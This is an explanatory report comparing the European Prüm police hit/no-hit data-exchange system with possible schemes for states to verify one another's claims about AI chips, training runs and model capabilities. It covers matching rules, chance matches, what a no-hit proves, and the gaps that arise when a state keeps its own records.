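# Query-based information sharing as a model for international AI verification

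## What is a hit/no-hit query, and why consider it for checking claims about AI?

A hit/no-hit query searches another party's records and returns only whether a match exists. European police forces have exchanged such queries about DNA profiles and fingerprints since the 2000s under the Prüm framework, a set of rules and systems named after the German town where seven states signed the founding treaty in 2005. Governments that agreed to limit artificial intelligence would want to check one another's claims about the computer chips they hold, the AI models they train and what those models can do, but few would open their data centres to a rival. A query that returns little more than a yes or no might let them check those claims without that access. No state has adopted such a scheme, and no published proposal seems to apply the police model to AI, so the analysis here draws on separate writings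 on policing, cryptography and arms control.

A burglary in Cyprus shows how the police version works. In November 2012, thieves in Nicosia stole a safe containing jewellery worth more than 260,000 euros. Investigators found fingerprints at a spot that fitted the neighbours' account of the escape. The prints matched nobody with legitimate access to the house, and a search of Cyprus's own database found no match. The laboratory then searched the databases of every state that had joined the fingerprint exchange and got a hit from Slovakia. The hit told the Cypriots that Slovakia had a matching print, but not whose it was. They sent the paperwork on 27 November and a day later had the biographical details and photographs of a Romanian man, whom police arrested the following April. The case comes from the UK government's *Annex I Anecdotal Case Studies*, a collection supplied by the states in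 the exchange.

A hit/no-hit query could check a chip's serial number in the same way as a fingerprint. Large AI models run on specialised processors, which data centres install by the thousand, and most makers already give each one a serial number, according to *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, an online post that outlines an organisation to track them. Suppose one state learns a serial number from a shipping document and has reason to think the chip is now in a second state, which has agreed to keep a declared register of the chips covered by an agreement. The first state sends the number, and the second state's system compares it with the register and returns only "hit" or "no hit". The first state does not learn how many chips the second has or where they are. To find out which site houses this one, it has to ask again.

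A hit is reassuring here because it means the state has declared the chip, whereas in Nicosia a hit counted against the burglar. A no-hit now needs an explanation.

### The five parts of a query

An agreement would have to settle five things: the question, the searchable records, the matching rule, the answer and the follow-up.

A hit/no-hit query needs a starting point, such as a fingerprint, a DNA profile or a serial number, and a reason for the search. According to EUR-Lex's summary, *Police cooperation automated search and exchange of data*, current European rules allow searches only in individual cases and require states to record their justifications.

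The searchable records contain only part of what the requested state knows. For fingerprints, EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)784* limits this "reference data" to the print and a reference number, with no name. States also choose whom to include. When the British government considered joining the system in 2015, it planned to let foreign forces search only the profiles and prints of people with a conviction.

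The matching rule sets how similar two records must be to count as the same. This is easy for serial numbers, which are either identical or not. A fingerprint from a wall may be smudged or partial, so software finds a likely match and a trained examiner has to confirm it. A loose rule produces chance matches and a strict one misses real ones, and states disagree about how strict to be. The Home Office's *Prüm Business and Implementation Case* (2015) acknowledged a worry that the Prüm standard for DNA was lower than the British one, and promised to release personal details only where the chance of a wrong hit was below one in a billion. The rule could be awkward to set for AI models, because it would have to determine whether a model still counts as the same one after a developer trains it for another week.

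The reply to a query is either a hit or a no-hit. The main attraction of this system is that queries put little burden on either side. British police sent 69 DNA profiles abroad through Interpol in 2014–15. In a trial that imitated Prüm, they sent 9,931 in under six months and got 118 hits. Nearly 99% of those searches therefore revealed nothing about any identifiable person to either the British or the foreign force.

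The requested state shares any details beyond the initial answer in a follow-up, and it can keep some control over their release. The Home Office planned to withhold the details of anyone whose profile dated from childhood unless the other state made a formal request for legal assistance. The 2024 revision of the rules, known as Prüm II, reduces this control by requiring states to send core identity data within 48 hours of a confirmed biometric match, unless a judge's authorisation takes longer. For a chip, the follow-up might be an address, a set of documents or a visit from inspectors. Rival states would probably argue about this part more than about the other four together.

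### Showing compliance without showing secrets

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. In the report's terms, the prover is the state that tries to demonstrate its compliance, and the verifier is the state or institution that assesses it. In a query, the requested state is the prover and the requesting state is the verifier. Under a mutual agreement, each state takes both roles.

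Governments care about verification because few will accept limits on themselves if a rival can cheat undetected. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. But the openness that shows compliance can also expose secrets that an adversary would use, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. An inspector who comes to a military base to look at nuclear weapons, for example, may leave with a good idea of the base's weak points. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared that they would learn how his regime protected itself and that foreign powers would use the knowledge to attack it. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification protocol, in large part because inspectors would have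 had to look into the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets.

In the Oxford account, the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond what it needs to, and how much the verifier has already learned from satellites and spies. A hit/no-hit query is meant to reduce the second of these, the unnecessary disclosure. A method that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing extra might face no tradeoff, but past methods mostly relied on human inspectors, who can notice and remember things unrelated to the check. Software can be more selective. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that engineers can write code that retains and transmits only what the job requires, and that both sides can inspect that code line by line, which they can't do with an inspector's memory.

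For AI, the most sensitive information is often where the chips are. A verifier would like to confirm that every chip is where the prover says it is, but an army that counts those chips as part of its strength will not want a rival to know their locations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* likewise describes the tradeoff between verification and secrecy as most severe where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal strategic information. A hit/no-hit query can confirm that a chip is on the register without revealing its location. A verifier who asks enough questions could still piece together much of the register, but the two sides can negotiate how much to reveal one answer at a time.

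The prover's other difficulty is that some claims are much harder to prove than others. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it. Harack and colleagues remark that the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. But no single demonstration can prove that a state has no other data centre, so the verifier has to build up confidence from many pieces of evidence. In practice, verifiers base the process on declared objects and sites, and look for omissions by separate means. They also rely on the number of chips being finite. If sales records show that a state bought 100,000 chips and the verifier can account for 97,000, then at most 3,000 are unaccounted for, provided that the state has not made chips in secret or smuggled them in.

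*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A query to a register helps mainly with what a state has declared. It can expose an omission only when the verifier already has a serial number from another source, as in the example of the shipping document. The records alone cannot show whether they are complete.

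### Chips, training runs and capabilities

States might want to check three kinds of claims, which correspond closely to the policy goals in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of the field by Scher and Thiergart (2024).

One kind of claim concerns the chips that a state holds, such as "every AI chip we own is in a declared data centre." Chips are the most natural target for a query because they are physical and can't be copied like data or code. A single company, TSMC, also makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes.

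Another kind of claim concerns training runs, such as "we have trained no model with more than 10^26 FLOP." A training run is the long computation that creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A run's FLOP count is the total number of these operations, not the number per second. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, a one with 25 zeros, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for good hardware of that time. In ninety days it performs about 3 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^25 needs some 3,200 chips for three months. The 3,000 missing chips in the example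 above could nearly have trained one of the leading models of 2024 in that time.

A limit in FLOP suits a yes/no answer because the verifier can use a threshold query, which asks whether a total exceeds the limit without revealing the total. But a fixed limit quickly becomes outdated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the computing used to train leading models doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and at that pace a training run of 10^25 FLOP would grow to 1.6 × 10^26 in two years. More fundamentally, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, expects such totals to reveal little about whether a state is keeping to an agreement, and wants evidence about individual computing jobs instead.

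The remaining claims are about capabilities, such as "this model scores below the agreed mark on a test of how much it helps someone build a biological weapon." There may be no record to search until somebody runs the test. Baker and colleagues also warn that even a perfectly verified score doesn't show whether the rule behind it addresses the danger that prompted it. This warning applies to training limits as well.

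Set side by side, the cases drift away from the police model as they go:

| Part | Fingerprint | Chip | Training run | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this print on file? | Is this serial number on the register? | Did any run exceed the limit? | Does this model score above the mark? |
| Searchable records | Prints with reference numbers | Declared chips | Logs of declared runs | The model itself |
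| Matching rule | Close resemblance, plus an examiner's judgement | Identical numbers | A sum against a limit | A test score against a limit |
| Answer that calls for follow-up | Hit | No-hit | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-up | Name and photograph | Site, documents, inspection | Logs, or a partial rerun | More tests |

The requested state can answer a query about a chip by looking up a record. It has to calculate a total to answer one about a training run, and run an experiment to answer one about a capability.

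### Records about others and records about oneself

The biggest difference from policing is who keeps the records. Slovakia held a fingerprint of a Romanian who had burgled a house in Cyprus. It had no stake in the result and no reason to hide the print. Police databases mostly hold records on third parties, and the state that answers a query is hardly ever the one under suspicion. In AI verification, the state that keeps the register is the one being examined. It decides what to enter, its own system produces the answer, and an honest answer may incriminate it. Harack and colleagues plan for a prover that complies only as far as it thinks it would otherwise get caught, which is a sensible assumption when a state is answering queries about itself.

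The query itself can also reveal sensitive information. A request from Cyprus shows that Cyprus has a burglary to solve. From a query about a particular chip, the prover learns that the verifier knows about that chip, and the query may also point to the spy or customs officer who passed on its number. Harack sees the same problem in tests of models, because a prover that knows the questions in advance can prepare a model to pass them.

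Writers on AI have taken their models from arms control, which has long dealt with states that report on themselves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes nuclear safeguards, under which states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material and international inspectors measure it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) in Sweden compares three models, none of them from police cooperation: those safeguards, the inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. It concludes that an AI treaty will need a fourth model, probably a hybrid. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on continuous monitoring inside declared computing sites and on rerunning declared work. Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods, from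 satellite images to chips that report their own misuse, but none is a query to another state's records.

However, other parties hold some records about a state's chips, since manufacturers know what they made and sellers know where they shipped it. The Next Web (2024) reported on a proposal to give every chip a unique identifier and have an international registry track the chips that go into AI supercomputers. A verifier that could query such a registry would be in nearly the same position as the Cypriot police, because it would be asking someone with much less reason to lie. For training runs, the nearest equivalent is a company that rents out computing power, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes as a possible intermediary. But there is no such company to query when a government trains its models on its own hardware, and the only people who know what an unreleased model can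 do may be those who built it.

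## How does the European police system work?

The system through which Slovakia answered Cyprus began in 2005 as a treaty among Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain. They agreed to let one another run automated searches of their DNA, fingerprint and vehicle databases, and ten more states joined over the next few years. In June 2008 the Council of the European Union wrote the arrangement into EU law with two Council Decisions, which gave all 27 members until August 2011 to comply. *Forensic DNA Profiles Crossing Borders in Europe* (van der Beek, 2011) reported that many were late and that only eleven were exchanging DNA profiles at the time.

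Under the treaty, each state keeps its own DNA records on its own computers and runs other states' searches there, so there is no European DNA database. A government that let a rival check its list of AI chips would probably insist on the same arrangement.

### Sending a DNA profile abroad

The DNA profiles that police exchange are short codes, not whole genomes. Each profile records up to two values at each of a standard set of places in the DNA, which scientists chose because they vary widely between people. Some profiles come from known people, usually suspects or convicts. Others come from stains, such as blood or saliva that an unidentified person left at a crime scene.

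Van der Beek, then custodian of the Dutch DNA database, lists seventeen steps in a search. Suppose the DNA profile from a stain matches nobody in the Dutch national database. Software first copies the profile into a separate Prüm database, which contains only the profiles the Netherlands lets other countries search. The rules exclude mixtures of several people's DNA and profiles that have already matched a person. A state can also hold back other profiles, such as those of its laboratory staff, which it keeps to detect contamination.

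The Dutch then choose which of the states they are connected to they want to ask, from one to all of them. A program encrypts the profile and attaches it to an email, which travels over a secure European network called TESTA. If they ask Austria, Austria's copy of the program decrypts the attachment and puts the profile in a holding database. A second program picks it up, compares it with Austria's Prüm database and leaves the result in the holding database, and the first program emails the result back. No one in Austria has to do anything by hand, and the Dutch never log in to the Austrian database.

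Officials in both countries can see the result. The Austrians also have the Dutch profile, because their computer needed it for the comparison. The revised rules in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Prüm II Regulation* (2024) also let them mark their own record to show that a foreign stain has matched it. Police forces that want to catch the same burglar have little reason to mind the other side learning this much, but a state asking about a rival's chips would mind.

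The reply also contains more than the term "hit/no-hit" suggests. A no-hit reply includes administrative details, such as times, country codes and reference numbers. A hit reply also includes the matching DNA profile from the requested state's database and a code showing whether the profile belongs to a known person, but not the person's name. The requesting state needs the profile so its own expert can confirm the match. A reply to a query about a serial number could leave out the matching record.

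### From a match to a name

Once a Dutch expert has confirmed the match, the Dutch can ask Austria who the person is. In the original system, they send this request through the ordinary channels of mutual legal assistance, either from police to police or through the judicial authorities, and national law governs what the Austrians hand over. The Austrians use the reference number in the hit to find the right file.

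Prüm II's 48-hour deadline applies only to the most basic details, called core data. Under Article 47, the 48 hours start once an expert has manually confirmed the match and the requesting state has sent a description of the facts and the type of offence. For a known person, the core data include names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality and gender, along with when and where police took the sample and for what offence. For an unidentified stain, they cover only the circumstances of the sample and the criminal case. Police must request anything further under a separate 2023 directive.

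Article 47 leaves it partly unclear how far a state can still refuse. It provides that core data "shall be returned", but it also leaves each release to a human decision. The description of the facts is meant to let officials assess whether the request is proportionate under the law of the state providing the data. When the request comes from Europol, the EU's police agency, the state "shall decide whether to return" the data. The difference in wording suggests that member states normally owe one another the data but owe Europol only a decision. Rivals drafting an AI agreement would have to choose between these two obligations, and a promise only to decide would be much less useful to a verifier.

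For DNA, the two states can also swap roles. If the Dutch profile matches one from an unsolved Austrian case, the Austrians may confirm the match and send their own description of the facts. The Dutch then have to supply the core data.

### Comparing whole databases

States exchange DNA mostly in bulk, unlike the fingerprint from Nicosia, which was a single query about one burglary. Van der Beek explains that when two states first connect, each sends the other all its unidentified stains. After that, the preferred practice is to send every new or modified profile, whether from a stain or a person.

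Sending people's profiles as well as stains saves a lot of repetition. Suppose a Dutch stain matches nobody in Austria's database this year, and next year the Austrian police take a sample from the man who left it. They send his profile to the Netherlands, as they do with every new profile, and it matches the stain there. The Dutch don't need to resend all their old stains every few months to find him. Eventually the two states have compared every stain in each country with every person in the other's database, and have hardly sent anything twice. The drawback is that each state gives its partners a nameless DNA profile of nearly everyone it adds to its database.

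The Prüm II Regulation makes bulk comparison of DNA profiles compulsory. When a state connects to the new system, it must compare all its profiles with those of every other state and Europol, in batches that it arranges with each of them. After that, it must regularly compare its new profiles. The same article allows searches only "in the framework of individual cases". This is presumably compatible with bulk comparison because each profile belongs to some case file, so the phrase does not seem to limit DNA searches much.

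Comparing chips in bulk could reveal more than single queries. A manufacturer could submit the serial number of every chip it had sold into a country, learn which ones were missing from the declared register, and repeat this with each quarter's sales. But if it sent the numbers as openly as police send DNA profiles, the country would learn exactly which chips the manufacturer knew about. A government that meant to cheat could then declare those chips and hide the others.

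Each state announces how many fingerprint searches it can handle per day, with separate figures for known people and unidentified prints, and the other states must stay within these limits. The limits are meant to prevent overloading rather than to protect secrecy.

### Who may take part

A state must pass an evaluation before it can exchange any category of data. The Council of the European Union's *Implementation of the provisions on information exchange of the "Prüm Decisions"* (2026) describes the procedure. The state fills in a questionnaire, carries out a pilot run and hosts a team of evaluators from other participating states. The team reports to the Council, which consults the European Parliament and then decides whether the exchange may begin. DNA, fingerprints and vehicle data each require a separate evaluation, and the state must also show that it meets the data protection rules.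 Ten states, including Germany and the Netherlands, did not need the DNA evaluation because they had joined under the original treaty.

Switzerland and Liechtenstein recently took the fingerprint test together, and the process lasted more than a year and a half even though they are friendly neighbours that share a database. Liechtenstein keeps all its prints in the Swiss database, much as a Swiss canton does. The Council sent Switzerland a questionnaire in November 2024 and Liechtenstein one in July 2025. The two countries completed a successful pilot run with Austria, and the evaluators visited in January 2026 and reported in April. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision on the determination of the date* (2026) then allowed member states to send them fingerprint data from 1 July.

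The entry test covers a candidate state's laws, procedures and technology. The Council's summary mentions no check that the database contains everyone it should. States also differ in what they let others search. Ireland allows searches of DNA profiles from convicted people, suspects and crime stains, while Malta also includes several other groups, such as victims, missing persons and relatives of the missing. Each state tells the others which categories it includes, and they appear to accept the contents without checking them. A similar entry test would therefore not show whether a declared register of AI chips was complete.

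Countries outside the EU can also take part. Norway has an agreement with the EU, and Britain exchanges data under its post-Brexit trade deal. In the summer of 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, consulted the public on opening the exchange to other "trusted non-EU partners". According to Biometric Update's *Europe seeks feedback on plan for sharing biometric data* (2026), the Commission could suspend or revoke the access of a partner that failed to meet the conditions. Rival states in an AI verification system would want a similar power, since a state that meets the conditions when it joins may not do so later, but they would have trouble agreeing on who should hold it.

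### Vehicle records

Vehicle searches have no second step. A state that has a complete registration or chassis number can search another state's records through Eucaris, a network that European countries set up under a treaty of their own. The reply contains details of the vehicle and its owner, without anyone having to confirm the match or request the name separately. The police can also search by owner, but only if the requested state's law allows it and the owner is a suspect or a convicted person. They must also supply the person's full name and date of birth.

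The difference between vehicle and DNA searches probably has two causes. A chassis number either matches or it doesn't, so no expert needs to review the result. Governments also seem to regard car ownership records as less sensitive than DNA records.

A chip register could easily work like Eucaris, the vehicle system, and return the owner and address at once, but few governments would agree to reveal the address so readily. A chip query would therefore need to combine exact matching, as in Eucaris, with a separate follow-up, as in the DNA system.

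### The router

The 2008 rules required every state to connect directly to every other, so each state needed at least 26 connections for each type of data. Among 27 states, that comes to 351 links for DNA and another 351 for fingerprints, and two administrations have to set up and maintain each link. The network still has large gaps. According to the Council of the European Union, in February 2026 Austria could exchange fingerprints with 28 other states, but Ireland and Italy could each do so with only three.

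Prüm II replaces the direct links for biometric data with a central router, so each state needs only one connection. A state submits a DNA profile, fingerprint or facial image, and the router forwards it to all the other states at once, or to those the user selects. Each state's system searches its own database automatically. The router collects the matches, ranks them by closeness if the requesting state wants this, and sends back the list. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large databases for police and border authorities, describes the design as "hub-and-spoke".

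eu-LISA will keep a log of who asked, when, which databases received the question and which replied. It normally has to delete the entries after three years. The law forbids the agency any access to the personal data that pass through the router. This barrier seems to be more legal than technical, because the router has to compare the biometric data to rank the matches. EU members can accept a legal promise from an agency that they jointly oversee. Rival states might also like a neutral intermediary that carries and logs questions, but they would want proof that it could not read the contents.

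The router will also handle facial images, which the original system did not cover. States must open images of suspects and convicted people to searches, and may include images of victims if their own law permits it. Because the data are sensitive, police can search them only when investigating or preventing an offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison. As with DNA and fingerprints, a trained person must confirm a match before the police can obtain core data.

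Europol also joins the exchange. It holds biometric data from countries outside the EU, including some from war zones. National police have often been unable to use these data. Member states will be able to search them through the router, and Europol will be able to use them to search member states' databases.

### An index of police records

The revised rules also set up the European Police Record Index System, or EPRIS, which lets police search for a person by name. Each participating state makes an index of suspects and convicted people from its police databases. Joining is voluntary, but a state may search other states' indexes only if it opens its own. Software converts the names and aliases in the indexes and queries into strings of letters and numbers, and the system compares these codes. The binding articles require this conversion only for names and aliases, not for other entries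 such as dates of birth and nationalities.

A search must use at least two of three items: first name, family name and date of birth. The reply gives the number of matches, their quality, the states that hold them and a reference number for each. Unlike a DNA hit, it does not include the matching record. The requesting state decides which matches are worth pursuing and sends a reasoned request for each through Europol's secure messaging system. The state holding the record must deal with the request "without delay", but it has no 48-hour limit and can refuse to share the record.

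EPRIS is closer to what rival states would want than the DNA exchange is, because it disguises names in the query as well as in the records and leaves the follow-up to the state that receives the query. The reciprocity rule would suit them too, since each side would have to open its records only if it got access to the other's. But the rule would give a rival no reason to make its records complete.

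### The timetable

The EU adopted the Prüm II Regulation on 13 March 2024, but the router is still under construction. In September 2025, eu-LISA began developing a first version, which can pass messages between states but does not process biometric data. The agency planned to finish that version in 2026, according to its *Outlook*, and budgeted 1.8 million euros for Prüm II that year, out of almost 239 million in operational spending.

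Some of the rules and systems surrounding the router are in place. On 8 June 2026 the Commission adopted rules for biometric searches through the router (European Commission, *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1064 de la Comisión*, 2026), along with Decision 2026/1065 on EPRIS and Decision 2026/1066 on vehicle data. Four days later, the EU switched on a search portal and a store of identity data on non-EU nationals (eu-LISA, 2026). The router will connect to both, so that police can search them together with the national databases.

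eu-LISA has scheduled the router to start in the second quarter of 2027. The Commission can set the date only after eu-LISA has completed a full test with the member states and Europol. States may use the router from that date and must do so a year later, although the Commission can postpone the obligation by up to another year. If the agency keeps to its schedule, the router will become compulsory in the spring of 2028, or 2029 at the latest. States have two years from the router's start to make their facial images searchable, which also takes them to 2029. EPRIS will get its own starting date once Europol has tested it. Until the router opens, police will go on sending DNA profiles and fingerprints over the direct links.

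## What do a hit and a no-hit prove?

A DNA hit means that two profiles agree at enough places to satisfy the matching rule. Usually they agree because they come from the same person, but two strangers can by chance share every value that both laboratories measured, and the hit looks the same in either case. A no-hit is harder still to interpret, because a search can fail even when the other state has the record.

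### The matching rule

A DNA profile records two values at each of several places in the genome, called loci. In the Prüm system, two profiles match if they have the same two values at six or more loci. A fresh sample from a suspect can yield fifteen loci or more, but a damaged bloodstain may yield only six or seven. Laboratories in different countries have also used different test kits, which measure different sets of loci. The software can compare only the loci that both profiles contain, so even two long profiles may have only seven that can be compared.

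The European Commission's *Decyzja wykonawcza Komisji (UE) 2026/1064* (2026), which sets the technical rules for the new router, keeps the minimum for a match at six loci. A new profile of a known person must now contain at least ten loci before a state may send it out for searching, but a stain profile still needs only six. A ten-locus profile can match a six-locus stain profile at no more than six loci.

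### Why strangers match

Tully and Pope (2014), in *Statistical Study*, estimated how many false matches Britain would get if it joined the exchange. They used a simple formula:

expected chance matches = n × N × Pm

Here n is the number of records on one side, N is the number on the other, and Pm is the probability that two records from different people match at random. Pm is the product of the match probabilities of the individual loci, which assumes that people inherit each locus independently of the others. The number of comparisons is n × N, so if both databases double in size, the expected number of chance matches quadruples.

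*Cross-Border Exchange and Comparison of Forensic DNA Data* (Toom, 2018) describes a trial in January 2008 in which the English authorities compared 2,159 Dutch profiles from unsolved crimes with the almost four million profiles in their own database. They got 45 candidate matches but considered only five of them real after further testing. The trial involved about 8.6 billion comparisons, so forty false matches imply an average Pm of about 5 in a billion. Even with an error rate that low, eight out of every nine hits were wrong.

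The two figures are compatible because Pm describes a single comparison, whereas the reliability of a hit also depends on how many real matches exist. If T is the number of real matches the search finds, the share of hits that are real is T / (T + n × N × Pm), which for the trial is 5 / (5 + 40), or 11%. Tully and Pope point out that T can't be predicted statistically, because it depends on how many offenders are active in both countries. The same matching rule could therefore work well between neighbouring countries but badly between countries that share few criminals.

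Pm also varies enormously with the length of the profiles. Tully and Pope estimated how many chance matches would result from comparing all 5.6 million profiles of people in the British database with the whole German database. Dividing their estimates by the number of comparisons gives the approximate odds in the second column below. The last column comes from French and Dutch experience because Britain was not yet exchanging profiles.

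| Matching loci | Odds that two strangers match | Expected chance matches, Britain and Germany | Share of hits that were real, France and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 22 million | 2,240 | 26–38% |
| 7 | 1 in 340 million | 4,110 | 82–94% |
| 8 | 1 in 8 billion | 220 | about 98% or more, for 8 loci and above |

The British would expect more false matches at seven loci than at six, but only because Germany had about 250,000 seven-locus profiles and fewer than 9,000 six-locus profiles.

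The average from the Dutch-English trial was probably a mixture of this kind. Short profiles could have produced nearly all the false matches even if they were a small share of the total. At the six-locus odds, about 220 short profiles among the 2,159 would have accounted for all forty.

The formula's estimates have been fairly close to real results. Tully and Pope used it to estimate 259 chance matches between French crime stains and the German database, and the actual number was 211. For French stains and the Dutch database, the estimate was 57 and the actual number was 51.

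These numbers make the Home Office's promised limit of one false match in a billion look less reassuring, if the limit applies to each comparison. Comparing every person in the British database with every German profile takes about 5.8 trillion comparisons, so a rate of one in a billion would produce about 5,800 false matches. Tully and Pope recommended that Britain normally require ten matching loci before releasing anyone's details. With ten loci, they expected only a handful of false matches across all the countries they studied.

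### What follows from a false hit

A false hit does little harm if an expert catches it before the police act. However, one professional Toom interviewed knew of people whom police had arrested without the necessary checks. They remained suspects until it emerged that the match was false, or that they had been abroad or in prison at the time of the crime.

False hits also inflate the official statistics. According to Santos and Machado's *Patterns of exchange of forensic DNA data in the European Union* (2017), the five states with the most matches reported 19,873 between them in 2015. They warn that such totals include chance matches, and cite a conservative estimate that about a third of matches are confirmed. By that estimate, the five states had about 6,600 confirmed matches, only some of which police pursued.

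Even a real match shows only that a person's DNA was in the sample. That person may be a victim, a passer-by, an investigator or a worker at the factory that made the swabs. For this reason, Tully and Pope advised Britain to check every match against the profiles of people who might have contaminated the evidence, including laboratory staff and manufacturers' employees.

If every chip has a unique serial number, Pm is zero, and chance matches won't occur however many comparisons are made. A false hit would require a copying error that produced another chip's number, or someone deliberately putting a declared number on an undeclared chip. But a hit would still prove only that the number was on the register, just as a DNA match proves only whose DNA was in the sample. Comparisons between AI models are less exact and could produce false matches.

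### Near matches

The matching rule can also fail to match two profiles from the same person. Someone may have mistyped a number or misread a result, or a degraded sample may have yielded only one of the two values at a locus. Some mutations hide a value from one test kit but not from another. To catch such errors, the original Prüm software also reports near matches, in which at least six loci agree and one further value differs. Both states then look for a mistake in their original laboratory data. If they find none, they treat the result as a no-hit.

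This safeguard produced many false alarms. By July 2011, van der Beek reports, the Netherlands had accumulated 10,138 matches with ten other countries, and 3,676 of them matched at six loci and mismatched at one. Calculations showed that chance explained why there were so many of these near matches. The main cause was a group of more than 600,000 German profiles that each contained the same eight loci, one of which Dutch laboratories didn't normally measure. That left seven loci to compare, and since the mismatch could occur at any of them, strangers had many more ways to nearly match than to match exactly.

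The Dutch found one real match among the 3,676, but this is not a measured success rate because they ignored most of the near matches. They followed up a near match only if the crime was more serious than a burglary or a car theft, the match was with a known person, and a lost value could explain the mismatch. The near matches they ignored may have included more real ones.

Near matches with nine or ten agreeing loci were rare, but some were real. The 2026 rules reflect this experience. According to the European Commission, they now require at least eight agreeing loci for a near match with an outright mismatch. Six are still enough if the difference is very small or if one profile has a wildcard, a symbol that stands for an uncertain value. The new rule would have removed most of the 3,676 Dutch near matches, probably including the real one.

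### How strict should the rule be?

Requiring more matching loci reduces false hits but misses more real ones. Raising the minimum from six to seven discards six-locus hits. At the French and Dutch rates, 62 to 74 of every hundred such hits are false and 26 to 38 are real. Raising it from seven to eight discards seven-locus hits, of which only 6 to 18 per hundred are false and 82 to 94 are real. The first increase therefore makes much more sense than the second, unless false hits are very harmful.

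States have not agreed on the minimum standard for a match. Toom found that some experts wanted a higher minimum to protect innocent people, while some states opposed raising it because they would miss too many matches. How much a false match or a missed match matters also depends on the case. A detective may be willing to check three false leads to solve a murder but not to recover a stolen car.

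Tully and Pope offered Britain two ways to handle this. It could withhold all stains with fewer than eight loci, or it could send everything and follow up the shorter matches only in the most serious cases. The second option would preserve more leads but could look bad afterwards, because the police might have had the means to identify an offender and not used it. In the long run, they suggested, software could calculate how much more likely the match is if the profiles come from one person than if they come from two. Officials would then weigh that figure against the amount of known cross-border crime and the seriousness of the offence.

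A second test avoids much of the compromise. A loose rule can find the candidates, and the laboratory can then measure more loci in the stored sample and confirm them with a strict rule. If each extra locus eliminates 14 of every 15 chance matches, as the step from six to seven roughly does, four extra loci leave about one chance match in 50,000.

A second test is possible only if the sample still exists and someone will pay for the test. According to data that states gave Tully and Pope, Austria retested the person's sample after every hit, France did no retesting, and Germany had no standard practice. Britain could no longer add loci to some of its oldest profiles, which had only six, because it had destroyed the stored samples after a human rights ruling. An AI agreement that relied on a quick first query would likewise have to make the prover keep the evidence needed for a stricter check.

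The state that answered can also confirm or rule out a match. The European Commission provides for cases in which the requested state has a second, longer profile of the same person. If the extra loci rule out the match, the requested state reports this to the requesting state through the router instead of sending the details.

### What a no-hit leaves open

In late summer 2011, someone stabbed a man to death in a city in north-western Germany. The police found a fingerprint on a door frame, and although the case had no obvious link to another country, a Prüm search got a hit from Bulgaria. The Bulgarians supplied the details within three hours of the request, and police arrested the suspect in Austria the next day. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) cites the case as a success for the system. If Germany and Bulgaria had not set up their fingerprint link, the search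 would have returned nothing from Bulgaria and the German police would have had no particular reason to ask, so the case would probably have gone differently.

The European Commission reports that in December 2020, 28% of the possible connections between states for DNA data, 29% for fingerprints and 11.6% for vehicle data did not exist. Some states had connected only to certain partners to save money and staff. The Commission concluded that a no-hit was "not a reliable indication" that other states had no data.

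The gaps have since narrowed, but the links that states had reported to the Council of the European Union by February 2026 suggest that about 15% of DNA connections and 22% of fingerprint connections between EU members were still missing. Italy could exchange DNA data with only eight of the 26 other members, so a no-hit for Italy did not rule out a match in the other eighteen national databases.

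The router should close most of these gaps, but it won't add people to the databases. Santos and Machado found that the DNA databases of Portugal, Malta and Cyprus each covered less than 0.1% of the national population, while France's covered 4.65% in 2015, although the French figure may count some people more than once. At the end of 2013, Cyprus had opened the profiles of 335 convicted people to Prüm searches. A no-hit from France therefore rules out many more potential suspects than one from Cyprus. A search also misses any records a state has chosen to keep closed.

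A record can be open to searches and still be impossible to compare. About a thousand Cypriot profiles came from an older test kit that shared too few loci with the British one, so Tully and Pope judged them unsuitable for comparison with British data. Errors also cause misses. The near-match rule tolerates only one difference, so two mistakes in the same pair of profiles turn a real match into a no-hit.

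The router at least reports a no-hit differently from a failure to answer. If a national system doesn't respond in time, the router sends the requesting state a timeout message, and officials decide whether to repeat the search. It sends a different message if the other state's system doesn't support the search. A query system for AI would need the same distinction. Otherwise, a state could avoid an awkward question by letting its server go down, and the lack of a response could be mistaken for a no-hit.

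A little arithmetic shows how much a no-hit is worth. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a matching record exists, and let m be the probability that the search would miss it. After a no-hit, the probability that the record exists is:

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose a detective thinks there is a 50% chance that a burglar's profile is on file in one other EU state, with each state equally likely. With 28% of the links missing and no other source of error, a no-hit lowers the probability to 22%. If the search missed only one record in a hundred, a no-hit would lower it to about 1%. If the search was certain to miss the record, the probability would stay at 50%.

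In police work, m depends mostly on accident and expense. But a prover that keeps its own records would leave out what it wanted to hide, so for a secret data centre m could be close to 1 even if the rest of the register were perfect. Without a separate check on the records, finding no violations in them would then provide almost no evidence of compliance.

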